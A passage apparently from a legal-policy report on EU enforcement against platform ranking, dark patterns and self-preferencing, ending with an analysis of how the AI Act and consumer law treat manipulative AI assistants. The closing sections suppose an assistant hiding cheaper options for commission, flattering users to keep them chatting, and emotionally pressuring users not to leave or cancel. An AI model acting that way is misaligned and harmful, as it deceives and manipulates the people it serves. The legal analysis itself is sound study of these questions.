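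Article L.111-7 has the same weakness as the Austrian law, because it imposes a general duty on a category of services. France can apply it to a booking site in Paris, but risks losing a case against one in Amsterdam or Dublin wherever the article demands more than EU law does. The smaller French sites would then have the stricter duty and the largest foreign ones would escape it, nearly the reverse of what Parliament intended in 2016. These judgments came too late to explain the lack of fines after the 2020 survey, though foreign platforms could already have made the same argument under the directive.

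The Google and Amazon cases show two ways France has acted against platforms based abroad. Google settled, so no court had to decide whether France could prosecute an Irish company over its hotel star ratings. Ireland has the same ban on misleading practices because it comes from an EU directive. Amazon objected that the DGCCRF had no powers outside France. The administrative court replied that the investigators had sent their questions by email without leaving the country, that some of the sellers were French, and that amazon.fr mainly served French customers. Part of the order rested on the P2B Regulation, which applies throughout the EU. The court saw no need to refer Amazon's questions about EU law to the Court of Justice.

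A decision by the Conseil d'État on 14 January 2026 slightly widened the scope for national rules. In 2020, France had capped the price of hand sanitiser, and a Belgian online pharmacy had sold it to French customers for slightly more. The pharmacy argued that Belgian law applied, and that the cap would force it to sell at a loss because it bought its stock on markets without one. The lower courts had rejected its case under the directive's exclusion for contractual obligations in consumer contracts. The Conseil d'État relied on a different ground, holding that an affordable price was an essential property of the product during the shortage. The cap was therefore a requirement for goods, and the directive doesn't cover such requirements.

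Wery (2026), in *La directive sur le commerce électronique vidée de sa substance*, calls this reading wrong and unprecedented, and objects that the Conseil refused to consult the Court of Justice. The reading is strained, since it treats a price as a property of a gel. Even if the reasoning survives, it would hardly save a ranking duty, which regulates the online service itself. France's better argument would be the exclusion for consumer contracts that the lower courts used, because ranking information can influence whether someone signs one. The Conseil d'État left the question of that exclusion open.

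### When a fine deters

Suppose a booking site hides its commissions because it earns more that way. If an authority imposes a fine *F* with probability *p*, the expected fine is *pF*. If the site cares only about money, it will disclose its commissions only if *pF* exceeds what it gains by hiding them.

With the maximum fine of €375,000 and an even chance of paying it, the expected cost is €187,500, and any larger gain makes the breach worthwhile. An even chance is generous. In the 2020 survey, the DGCCRF wrote 4 reports towards fines for 32 platforms that broke the rules. That is one in eight, and only among platforms it had already inspected. In the Lyon example, the site earns €28 each time it moves a traveller from the €125 hotel to the €140 one, so the thresholds also translate into bookings:

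| Fine | Chance of paying it | The breach pays above | Diverted bookings needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €375,000 (maximum under L.111-7) | 1 in 2 | €187,500 | about 6,700 |
| €375,000 | 1 in 8 | €46,875 | about 1,700 |
| €1.1 million (Google's settlement) | 1 in 2 | €550,000 | about 19,600 |
| €40 million (Shein's fine) | 1 in 2 | €20 million | about 714,000 |

A large site could divert 1,700 bookings very quickly. The calculation leaves out consequences such as bad publicity, legal fees and the order to stop, and Google's early correction suggests that these can be enough to end a practice that earns little. But the calculation also tends to overstate the fine's deterrent effect, because it assumes the maximum fine and counts a single gain, although the site may have hidden its commissions for years before anyone checked.

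French courts also do not always take away what a company gained. The DGCCRF's 2019 report describes a wine estate in Chablis that made an estimated €550,000 by illegally blending old wine into protected vintages. The court fined it €90,000, so the fraud would have been profitable even if the estate had been certain of getting caught.

A fine would have to be €40 million to deter a company that stands to gain €5 million and has a one-in-eight chance of being punished. French law has allowed fines on that scale since a 2021 revision of its consumer law. The *Rapport au président de la République* describes a civil fine of €300,000, which can rise to 4% of turnover depending on the illegal profit. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, 4% is €40 million. But this fine is for companies that persist in an unfair commercial practice, and it is available only when national authorities act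 together under the EU's consumer cooperation system.

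## What enforcement at EU level achieved

The European Commission can fine a company a percentage of its worldwide turnover under competition law, the DMA and the DSA, so its penalties are far larger than most French ones. The Commission's best-known ranking case, against Google's shopping service, took almost 14 years to reach a final judgment. People still disagree about whether the remedy worked.

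### How the Commission proved the Google Shopping case

A comparison shopping service lets people search for a product across many online shops. Google's competed with Kelkoo, Idealo, PriceRunner and others that relied on Google's search engine for much of their traffic. The Commission opened an investigation in November 2010 after some of these rivals complained. On 27 June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominant position in search.

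The Commission objected to the combination of two Google practices. Google showed its own comparison service in an illustrated box at or near the top of the results page, and it demoted rival comparison sites with algorithms that it did not apply to its own. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on the fourth page of results.

Hardly anyone looks at the fourth page of Google's search results. On desktop computers, the ten ordinary results on the first page received about 95% of the clicks, and the first result on the second page received about 1%. When experiments moved the top result to third place, it lost about half its clicks although its relevance had not changed, so Google could not attribute the difference in clicks to relevance alone.

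The Commission also cited traffic data showing that visits to Google's service had risen 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France since the abuse began in each country. After certain demotions, traffic from Google to some rivals suddenly fell by 85% in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Competition from Amazon might explain a slow decline in comparison sites, but not a sudden drop that followed a change to Google's algorithm.

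The General Court essentially confirmed the decision in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). The judges relied on the circumstances of the case, including how much rivals depended on Google's traffic and how hard that traffic was to replace. They did not rule that a dominant company may never favour its own services. An authority that uses competition law has to prove such circumstances again in each new case.

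### The dispute over the 2017 remedy

In its decision, the Commission gave Google 90 days to stop but didn't specify how. According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, the Commission set out only the principle of "equal treatment" for Google's service and its rivals, and left Google to work out the details. The firm found this surprising because Google had submitted several packages of commitments during the seven-year investigation.

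Google chose to auction places in the illustrated box. From September 2017 rival comparison services could bid for them, and Google's own service had to bid too (Fortune, 2018). In January 2018 the analytics firm Searchmetrics found that rivals held less than 1% of the places in the United Kingdom and about 2% in Germany. By the autumn their share had reached 32%, according to Search Engine Land.

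In November 2018, a group of comparison services told the Commission that the harm had "continued unabated". A later analysis of 10.5 billion clicks found that less than 1% of the traffic through Google Shopping reached rival comparison sites, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*. The 25 comparison sites that commissioned the analysis had an interest in the result.

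Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A rival comparison service can place an advertisement for a pair of shoes in the box, with its own name in small print underneath. Someone who clicks on the shoes goes straight to the shop and never visits the comparison site. The rival therefore works more like an advertising agency for the shop than like a site where people compare prices.

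The auction also left Google with an advantage. Suppose a click on the shoes is worth €0.50 to whichever service places the advertisement, and the winning bid is €0.45. If a rival wins, it keeps €0.05 and pays Google €0.45. If Google's shopping unit wins, it also keeps €0.05, but the €0.45 it pays stays within the company. Google therefore collects at least €0.45 of the €0.50 whoever wins, even though both bidders face the same terms, as the principle of equal treatment seems to require.

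Google defends the system in *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe*. It says that more than 700 groups of comparison services place advertisements and win "billions of clicks" for retailers, and argues that the Commission would have acted if the system had failed. The number of clicks is weak evidence against rivals' complaints, which are about where the clicks go. The Commission's inaction is better evidence that the system works, but regulators leave cases alone for many reasons, including a shortage of staff.

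Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026), in *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, studied this remedy and the later one under the DMA. They found clear evidence that each changed the layout and labels of Google's results page. An inspector can see a changed layout, but the rivals objected that it hadn't brought their visitors back.

On 1 July 2026, the Stockholm Patent and Market Court ordered Google to pay about €1.3 billion before interest to Klarna, which owns Google's rival PriceRunner. That is roughly a quarter of what PriceRunner had claimed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Did Google's 2017 'fix' Actually Fix Anything?*. The court ruled that Google's 2017 changes had not ended the abuse, as PPC Land reported. PriceRunner had alleged that the abuse lasted until the end of 2023, according to the Swedish Courts' *Google is to pay damages to PriceRunner* (2026). Most of the award, £950 million,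 concerns the British market, where the abuse began in January 2008.

PYMNTS reported that Google plans to appeal. In Germany, Idealo also argued that the abuse continued until 2023, in a case that produced the largest competition damages award by a German court, according to Wolters Kluwer.

These awards compensate competing businesses, not shoppers who paid too much because they never saw a cheaper offer. Damages on this scale may still deter Google more than a fine paid years ago.

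### Google Search under the DMA

The DMA's ban on self-preferencing was supposed to avoid another case like this. It has applied to Google since 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened an investigation 18 days later. On 23 July 2026, after 28 months, it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results. (The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) also covers a separate fine of €430 million over Google's app store.)

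The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) is much broader than the 2017 decision. It covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games. The finding against Google extends to the solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire".

*Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over what counts as a service distinct from the search engine. Google argued that a box of hotel offers was simply a modern search result, and that the Commission needed evidence of how people use it to prove otherwise. The Commission instead looked at what the box does. A traveller could choose dates and the number of guests, filter the hotels, move around an interactive map and compare up to four offers with prices. These features were enough to make it a hotel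 comparison service. The Commission could then see from the results page that rival services had no equivalent map or display.

This evidence is much easier to collect than traffic data from 13 countries. It still took more than two years, four formal requests for information and ten meetings. According to Rijo, a coalition of critics complained that the Commission had exceeded its statutory benchmark by about twelve months.

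The fine was small for Google, at about 0.13% of Alphabet's 2025 turnover against a legal maximum of 10%. The Commission reduced the fine partly because this was one of its first decisions under the DMA.

The threat of further penalties was more serious than the fine. Google had 60 days to comply, after which the Commission could adopt another decision imposing periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Alphabet's 2025 turnover, the maximum would be about €49 million a day, so ten days at that rate would have cost more than the fine.

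Google changed its results pages across Europe on 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline. One specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as real-time prices, Foo reported in *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*. Google's algorithm still decides the order.

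Someone looking for a room in Lyon may therefore see a large booking site first and the individual hotels further down. The hotels' prices, €140 and €125, no longer appear side by side, so the traveller has to click to find the cheaper one. Clicking on the booking site leads to another ranking, which commissions may also influence. The protection that Article 6(5) gives the booking site against Google doesn't extend to the traveller's dealings with the booking site.

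Google calls the new layout the largest drop in quality in the 29-year history of its search engine. It says that tests with millions of Europeans showed high dissatisfaction, and that earlier changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that all the figures come from Google and outsiders can't verify them.

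But industry groups also expect hotels and airlines to lose. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that Google's proposed solutions could favour intermediaries over businesses that sell directly. Like Google, these groups aren't neutral, because they want more direct bookings. But they welcomed the decision against Google and have no reason to help it discredit the DMA.

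Some of the damage may result from how Google chose to comply. The decision lets Google either give rivals the same prominence as its own services or remove its own services' prominence, and it doesn't require Google to remove useful prices. A company that wants the rule to look bad has some reason to comply in an unattractive way, although it would be hard to prove that Google did.

The Commission had called the changes Google was testing for hotels, flights and free shopping results "substantial progress towards compliance", and said it would monitor them. It was still assessing the changes for shopping advertisements and sports. Google said in July that it was considering an appeal, according to PPC Land.

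The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its search results, or AI Mode. Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, which the Commission is discussing. Rijo argues that the reasoning could extend to them fairly easily, because the Commission treats a display built mainly from licensed data as something other than a search result. The reasoning would still not cover a summary that recommends an independent hotel in return for a commission.

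### Deceptive and addictive design under the DSA

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, for its blue checkmark, an inadequate public archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. When X was called Twitter, it gave the checkmark to prominent accounts after checking who ran them. X later sold it to anyone who paid, without meaningfully verifying their identity, and still described the accounts as verified. The Commission had opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 and reached preliminary findings in July 2024.

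The checkmark case resembles the French case over Google's hotel stars. An investigator can compare the meaning of "verified" with what the company does, so the Commission could prove deception under the broad wording of article 25 without measuring how the checkmark changed users' behaviour. The DSA doesn't require platforms to verify users, but it prohibits them from falsely claiming to have done so. X could therefore comply by changing the label, and the decision gave it 60 working days to explain how it would end the deception. X challenged the fine in the General Court in February 2026.

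The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and on 24 October 2025 announced preliminary findings on the tools for reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. In the Commission's view, the tools required unnecessary steps and used dark patterns that could confuse people or discourage them from reporting. An investigator can document these features by counting the steps and recording the screens. Meta denied breaking the law and said that it had already changed its reporting tools. Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can reply before any decision, and they aren't binding.

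Proving that a design is addictive is harder. The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on addictive design almost two years later, on 6 February 2026. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features might harm users and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spent on the app at night.

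For this case the Commission used TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. It suggested that TikTok might have to gradually disable endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. TikTok contested the findings, and it had strong reason to, since these changes would affect the app's basic design and probably its advertising revenue.

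The Commission got its quickest result in a case about TikTok Lite, a simpler version of the TikTok app. In April 2024 TikTok launched a rewards programme on TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos and inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess risks before they launch features likely to have a critical impact, and the Commission suspected that TikTok hadn't done so. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it within days, and on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened, the Commission made legally binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

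AliExpress, the Chinese-owned marketplace, also avoided a fine on part of its case by offering commitments. The Commission opened proceedings in March 2024 over many suspected breaches, including the sale of illegal products and the way AliExpress explained its recommendations. In June 2025 the Commission made the company's commitments on several of these issues binding. They include clearer information about advertising and recommender systems, better checks on traders, and data access for researchers. If AliExpress breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it for that alone.

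On the same day, the Commission issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had failed to properly assess and reduce the risk of illegal products. That dispute is about how much moderation is enough, so it is much harder to settle with a promise to publish information.

### A court order for a lasting choice of feed

Users and campaign groups can sometimes act without waiting for the Commission. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, brought the Amsterdam case over Meta's failure to save users' choice of a feed without profiling. Users also had trouble finding the option.

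On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court, in preliminary proceedings, ordered Meta to make its feed without profiling easy to reach and to preserve the user's choice of feed. It gave Meta two weeks, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The judge relied on both the specific duty to offer a feed without profiling and the general ban on manipulative design. The judge considered that making users repeat their choice interferes with their freedom to decide, especially with national elections four weeks away. Anyone with a phone could test whether the app preserved the choice by selecting the feed without profiling, closing the app and reopening it.

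Meta announced an appeal and argued that the Commission and other EU regulators should decide such questions, because separate rulings in every country would break up the single market. This argument has some merit, because the order protected only users in the Netherlands and a judge in another country could read article 38 differently. But national courts can apply the DSA directly, and the Commission had already been investigating Meta for 17 months without resolving the question.

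The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size. At €100,000 a day, it would have reached its limit after 50 days, and Meta could then have kept its old design without paying more under that order. The order was still worth having because campaigners could have gone back to court for a higher penalty.

### Booking.com and the consumer authorities

National consumer authorities obtained changes closer to the hotel example without any court case. They can act jointly against a company that operates in several countries, with one authority in the lead. In December 2019, after an action led by the Dutch authority, Booking.com promised changes by 16 June 2020. It agreed to:

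- explain how it ranks results, and make clear whether a payment from the accommodation has influenced its position;
- make clear that "last room available" refers only to rooms on Booking.com;
- stop presenting an offer as limited in time if the same price would still be available afterwards;
- show discounts only when they represent genuine savings, and display the total price.

The authorities did this under the UCPD's general rules on misleading practices, more than two years before the blacklist entry on paid ranking took effect. Expedia made similar promises in December 2020. In January 2023 Google agreed to tell people booking through its flight and hotel services whether they were dealing with Google or another company, and to make clear that it does not verify its hotel reviews.

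Travellers got better information, but Booking.com didn't promise to change the order in which it lists hotels, and it paid no fine. If it had refused to cooperate, the authorities would have had to impose penalties under their own national laws.

Booking.com had good reasons to agree, since rewording a message costs little and fighting two dozen authorities separately would have been expensive. The authorities could check most of the promises by looking at the website, but they couldn't tell that way whether Booking.com had labelled every paid position.

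### Whether specific duties were enforced faster

Times in the table run from the formal opening of a case unless otherwise noted. A duty counts as "specific" if the law names the required or forbidden conduct.

| Case | Type of duty | Proof needed | Time taken | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Shopping | General: abuse of dominance | Dominance, better treatment, likely harm to competition | 6 years 7 months to decision; almost 14 years to final judgment | €2.42 billion fine; auction for rivals |
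| Google Search (DMA) | Specific: no self-preferencing | Distinct service, similar rival, better treatment | 2 years 4 months | €460 million fine; new results page |
| X | General: no deceptive design; specific: advertising archive, data access | Misleading label; missing or inadequate functions | Just under 2 years | €120 million fine; order to comply |
| Meta, reporting tools | Specific: easy reporting; general: no deceptive design | Obstructive steps and screens | 18 months to preliminary findings | None at that stage |
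| TikTok, addictive design | General: assess and reduce risks | Likely harm and inadequate safeguards | Almost 2 years to preliminary findings | None at that stage |
| TikTok Lite | Specific: assess risks before launch | No final finding | 105 days | Permanent withdrawal of the rewards programme |
| AliExpress, information duties | Mostly specific | No final finding | 15 months | Binding commitments |
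| Bits of Freedom v Meta | Specific: feed without profiling; general: no manipulative design | The choice is hard to find and doesn't last | A few months | Court order with daily penalties |
| Booking.com | General: no misleading practices | No final finding | 6 months from promise to deadline | Clearer ranking information and labels |

The two Google cases suggest that a specific duty is much faster to enforce. The DMA decision covered more services than the 2017 decision and took about a third of the time. But some of the time saved was probably due to work the Commission had done since 2010. It already knew Google's results page extremely well by 2024, and the courts confirmed the 2017 decision during the new investigation.

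Comparing duties within the same company gives better evidence, because the lawyers and the starting date are the same. AliExpress settled the case on its information duties in 15 months, by which time the case on its general duty to reduce risks had only reached preliminary findings. X received a decision on its checkmark, advertising archive and data access in just under two years, while the investigation into systemic risks was still open. TikTok settled a dispute over its advertising archive in December 2025, two months before the Commission reached even preliminary findings on addictive design.

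All three comparisons support the same conclusion, but they don't separate the effect of a duty's wording from the effect of what it costs to comply. An advertising archive costs TikTok much less than giving up endless scrolling, and companies settle disputes sooner when settling costs them less. The rewards programme was specific, small and easy to abandon, so its 105 days are a poor guide to how long a case against a company's main source of income would take.

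The Booking.com and checkmark cases also show that a general clause can work reasonably quickly when the facts are easy to check. In both cases, an investigator could compare a statement on the screen with the truth. By contrast, the order to treat rivals equally in Google Shopping left open whether Google had to equalise the chance to bid, the places in the box or the number of visitors, and the parties were still arguing about it in court nine years later.

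## How current EU law applies to manipulation by AI assistants

The platform cases mostly concerned rankings, labels and buttons that look much the same to every visitor, whereas an AI assistant can influence a person through conversation it produces just for them. The EU's AI Act has banned the most harmful forms of AI manipulation since 2 February 2025, and consumer law and the DSA cover some of the other forms.

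Three behaviours show how far these laws reach. In the first, an assistant recommends the €140 hotel in Lyon because the hotel pays the assistant's provider a commission, and doesn't tell the user. In the second, it praises users' ideas and agrees with their opinions to keep them chatting longer. In the third, it pressures users emotionally when they say goodbye or try to cancel, for example by claiming it will be lonely.

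### What the AI Act bans

An authority must prove every condition in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act. The AI system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have. This must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

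*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets each condition of the ban. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national authorities will probably start from them. The Commission applies the ban to general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised systems. It also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, because breaches carry the AI Act's highest fines.

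Subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to see, work without the person noticing. The Commission's examples include "misdirection", which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss other content. A broad reading could cover an assistant that describes a €140 hotel at length and never mentions a €125 one. But most of the other examples are hidden images and inaudible sounds, so a court would probably require something more covert than an omission.

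Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people, or objectively aim to, in a way that undermines their free choice. One example is a persuasive message tailored to someone's personal data. In the European Commission's view, a technique can be purposefully manipulative even if no human planned it. An assistant can learn manipulation from its training data, or from training on human feedback if manipulative answers earn better ratings. A provider therefore can't avoid the ban just by showing that nobody intended the behaviour. It has a better defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

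Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. The Commission would usually exclude hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake, if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards. It would be much harder to excuse an assistant that regularly and falsely reports that cheaper hotels are full, to the benefit of hotels that pay commission.

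The European Commission borrows its test for material distortion from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), under which a practice must be likely to change the average consumer's decision. But where manipulation is so personalised that an average person is a poor guide, the Commission allows an authority to consider the effect on a specific individual. This suits assistants well, because if one sent a user a message about their sleepless night last month, an authority could assess its effect on that user without guessing how a typical traveller would react.

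The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the available options and the risks and benefits of each. A traveller who never hears of the €125 room lacks that knowledge. An authority could therefore reasonably argue that both technique and distortion are present even in an ordinary hotel booking.

Paying €30 too much for a hotel would fall far short of the significant harm required. Such harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the European Commission considers its severity, duration and reversibility, as well as how vulnerable the person is. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that encourages suicide and one that sells fraudulent products at great cost to the buyer.

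The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but adds that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. If courts agree, small losses never become significant harm under the ban, however many people suffer them. This would be true even of a million such bookings, which would cost travellers €30 million in total.

### Children and other vulnerable users

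Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. An authority must still prove material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The lawmakers assumed that people with these vulnerabilities are already less able to protect themselves.

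The European Commission gives the example of a system that imitates human emotions so convincingly that children become attached to it, use it longer and grow anxious or dependent. It also mentions systems that target older people with expensive medical treatments or unnecessary insurance. Harm that adults might have to accept can be unacceptable for children, and the Commission recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain.

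Poverty counts as such a circumstance, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may too. Loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult is an obvious target for an assistant's flattery and pressure to keep talking, but an authority would have to bring that case under article 5(1)(a), which also requires proof of the technique.

### Fines, enforcers and cases

A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). National authorities can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, generally within 15 working days.

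Each member state appoints a market surveillance authority to enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it. When one company develops both the assistant and the model behind it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

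Sources give different dates for when enforcement became possible. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. Each is partly right, because the AI Act's chapter on penalties applied from the earlier date, while its chapter on market surveillance, which contains most of the investigative powers, applied from the later one.

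About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them. No case against an AI assistant appears to have become public by late 2026. Authorities had held their full powers for only about four months by then, so the absence of cases is weak evidence that assistants comply.

### The three behaviours under the AI Act

The hidden preference for the €140 hotel falls outside article 5 because the loss is too small, but the same behaviour could fall inside it with a more expensive product. Suppose a user asks for the best 25-year mortgage for €250,000, and the assistant hides an equally suitable loan at 3.5% and recommends a partner's loan at 4%. The user would pay about €20,400 more over the life of the loan. That is plausibly significant financial harm, though no court has set a figure.

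Flattery is harder to classify, because article 5 doesn't prohibit trying to keep users engaged. The European Commission gives two examples of AI companion apps that imitate human emotion to appeal to users. The prohibited app makes users emotionally dependent and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, while the permitted one makes them more engaged without causing unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. The difference is therefore largely in the likely effect on users, which an authority can't learn from reading a few conversations. An assistant usually doesn't violate the ban by calling a mediocre business plan brilliant, but it could by repeatedly affirming a user's suicidal thoughts.

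Emotional pressure not to leave looks more like a manipulative technique. The user can see it, but article 5(1)(a) can also cover influence that people notice and still can't resist. Harm is again the obstacle to applying the ban, since someone who feels guilty and chats for another ten minutes has lost little, and someone who keeps a €20 monthly subscription for another year has lost €240. The ban would become relevant if the pressure kept a dependent user awake night after night, or if it worked on a child.

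### When an answer is a commercial practice

The UCPD has no threshold of significant harm, as the European Commission points out, so a €30 loss can be enough. But it applies only to commercial practices, which it defines as conduct by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. "Product" includes services and digital content.

An assistant's explanation of how volcanoes form promotes nothing and would rarely raise a problem under the UCPD. A hotel recommendation that earns the provider a commission is closely connected with the sale of a room, and the connection is hard to deny if the assistant also completes the booking. A recommendation that earns the provider nothing, such as a restaurant suggested because many reviewers liked it, falls between these cases but is closer to a guidebook entry than to a sales pitch.

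A provider could object that it only passes on information about other companies' products. In a 2013 case, *RLvS*, the Court of Justice refused to apply the UCPD to a newspaper publisher that had printed sponsored articles without the advertising label German law required. The articles promoted the sponsors' products and didn't affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. But a provider that takes a share of each booking has a much more direct interest in the sale than that publisher. The EU has since blacklisted undisclosed payments for higher ranking in search results, a rule aimed at companies that present other sellers' products.

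The assistant is also a product, so the provider is dealing with its customers when the assistant tells users about its subscription or responds to their attempts to cancel.

A private conversation with an AI assistant can breach the UCPD, even if each user gets a different answer. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that a Hungarian cable company had engaged in a misleading commercial practice by giving a subscriber wrong information about a billing period, even though only that one customer was affected. However, an authority would normally look for a pattern before spending money on a case.

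### The three behaviours under the UCPD

The UCPD deals best with the hidden preference. Concealing the commercial purpose of a recommendation is a misleading omission if that purpose isn't already clear from the context and hiding it is likely to change the average consumer's decision. Many travellers would probably choose differently if they knew the assistant had passed over an equally suitable, cheaper room.

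The blacklist would spare the authority from proving that effect, but only if the assistant's answer counts as a search result. The UCPD's definition of ranking favours the authority because it covers the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses. The provider could reply that a single recommendation contains no ranking. It could also argue, as booking sites can, that the hotel paid for a booking and not "specifically" for a higher position.

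Either way, the breach is the concealment, so a provider whose assistant clearly discloses the commission and its influence has probably complied.

The UCPD mostly doesn't cover flattery. The Commission counts continuing to use a service as a decision that the UCPD protects, so flattery that prolongs chats could have a relevant effect. But praise for a user's poem is not a false claim about a product, and it isn't the harassment, coercion or undue influence that would make a practice aggressive. The authority would have to use the general clause, and after *Compass Banca* it couldn't rely on the general observation that people like praise. The case is easier if the flattery helps sell something, for instance if the assistant tells users that people with their good taste choose the premium plan.

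Pressuring a user to stay fits the rules on aggressive practices, at least when the user is trying to cancel a paid subscription. Courts deciding whether a practice is aggressive consider any onerous or disproportionate obstacles to ending a contract. One sad message probably isn't enough to make a practice aggressive, but five in a row before the assistant explains how to cancel might be. One blacklist entry prohibits explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy. An assistant's claim that it will be deleted if the user cancels is similar, but the assistant isn't the trader.

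| Behaviour | AI Act, article 5 | UCPD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden preference for a partner's hotel | Outside: the loss is too small | Probably unlawful if undisclosed; probably lawful if clearly disclosed |
| Hidden preference for a much costlier loan | Possibly inside | The same |
| Flattery that prolongs use | Usually outside; inside if it is likely to cause serious dependency or other significant harm | Usually lawful, unless it helps to sell something |
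| Pressure not to end a chat | Usually outside; stronger case for children and dependent users | Uncertain |
| Pressure not to cancel a subscription | Usually outside | Possibly aggressive, depending on how persistent it is |

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the additional duties by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million.

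ChatGPT was hard to classify legally as a search engine because the DSA's definition requires a search engine to let people search, in principle, the whole web, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer and often doesn't search at all. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued in February that the classification should depend on the service's function. The Commission took a similar approach and called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to queries partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

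It is unclear how far the duties extend to conversations without a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions. Even if the chat function isn't part of the search engine, they think it may be a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include when it assesses risks. That reading makes sense, since the same model writes the answer with or without a search. If OpenAI disagrees, flattery and emotional pressure will be among the first behaviours in dispute, because they occur mostly in ordinary conversation.

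The designation also does less about manipulation than it seems to. The DSA's ban on dark patterns, its labelling rule for advertisements and its duty to explain recommendations apply to online platforms, not to search engines. In its May 2026 review of the AI Act, the European Commission listed the dark-pattern ban among the extra safeguards for users of AI companions and mental-health chatbots. About three months later it classified the best-known chatbot as a type of service that the ban doesn't cover. (Parts of ChatGPT where users publish material for others, such as custom versions of the assistant, might still count as a platform.)

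OpenAI will instead have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to users' mental well-being and to consumer protection. It will also have to undergo yearly audits, give researchers access to data, and publish an archive of the ads it shows. The archive would help researchers study labelled ads, but a commission payment that influences an ordinary answer might never appear in it. The closest precedent for flattery is the European Commission's slow-moving case on TikTok's addictive design, brought under the same risk duties.

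Vermeulen and Lemoine also consider it plausible that ChatGPT will become a gatekeeper under the DMA, which regulates search engines too. The DMA's ban on self-preferencing would then apply to OpenAI, but it wouldn't prohibit ChatGPT from favoring independent hotels that pay commission.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The AI Act also regulates the models behind assistants. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce that risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply.

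The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always examine, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. A signatory must test its model for this risk, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add safeguards where necessary, and report the results to the AI Office.

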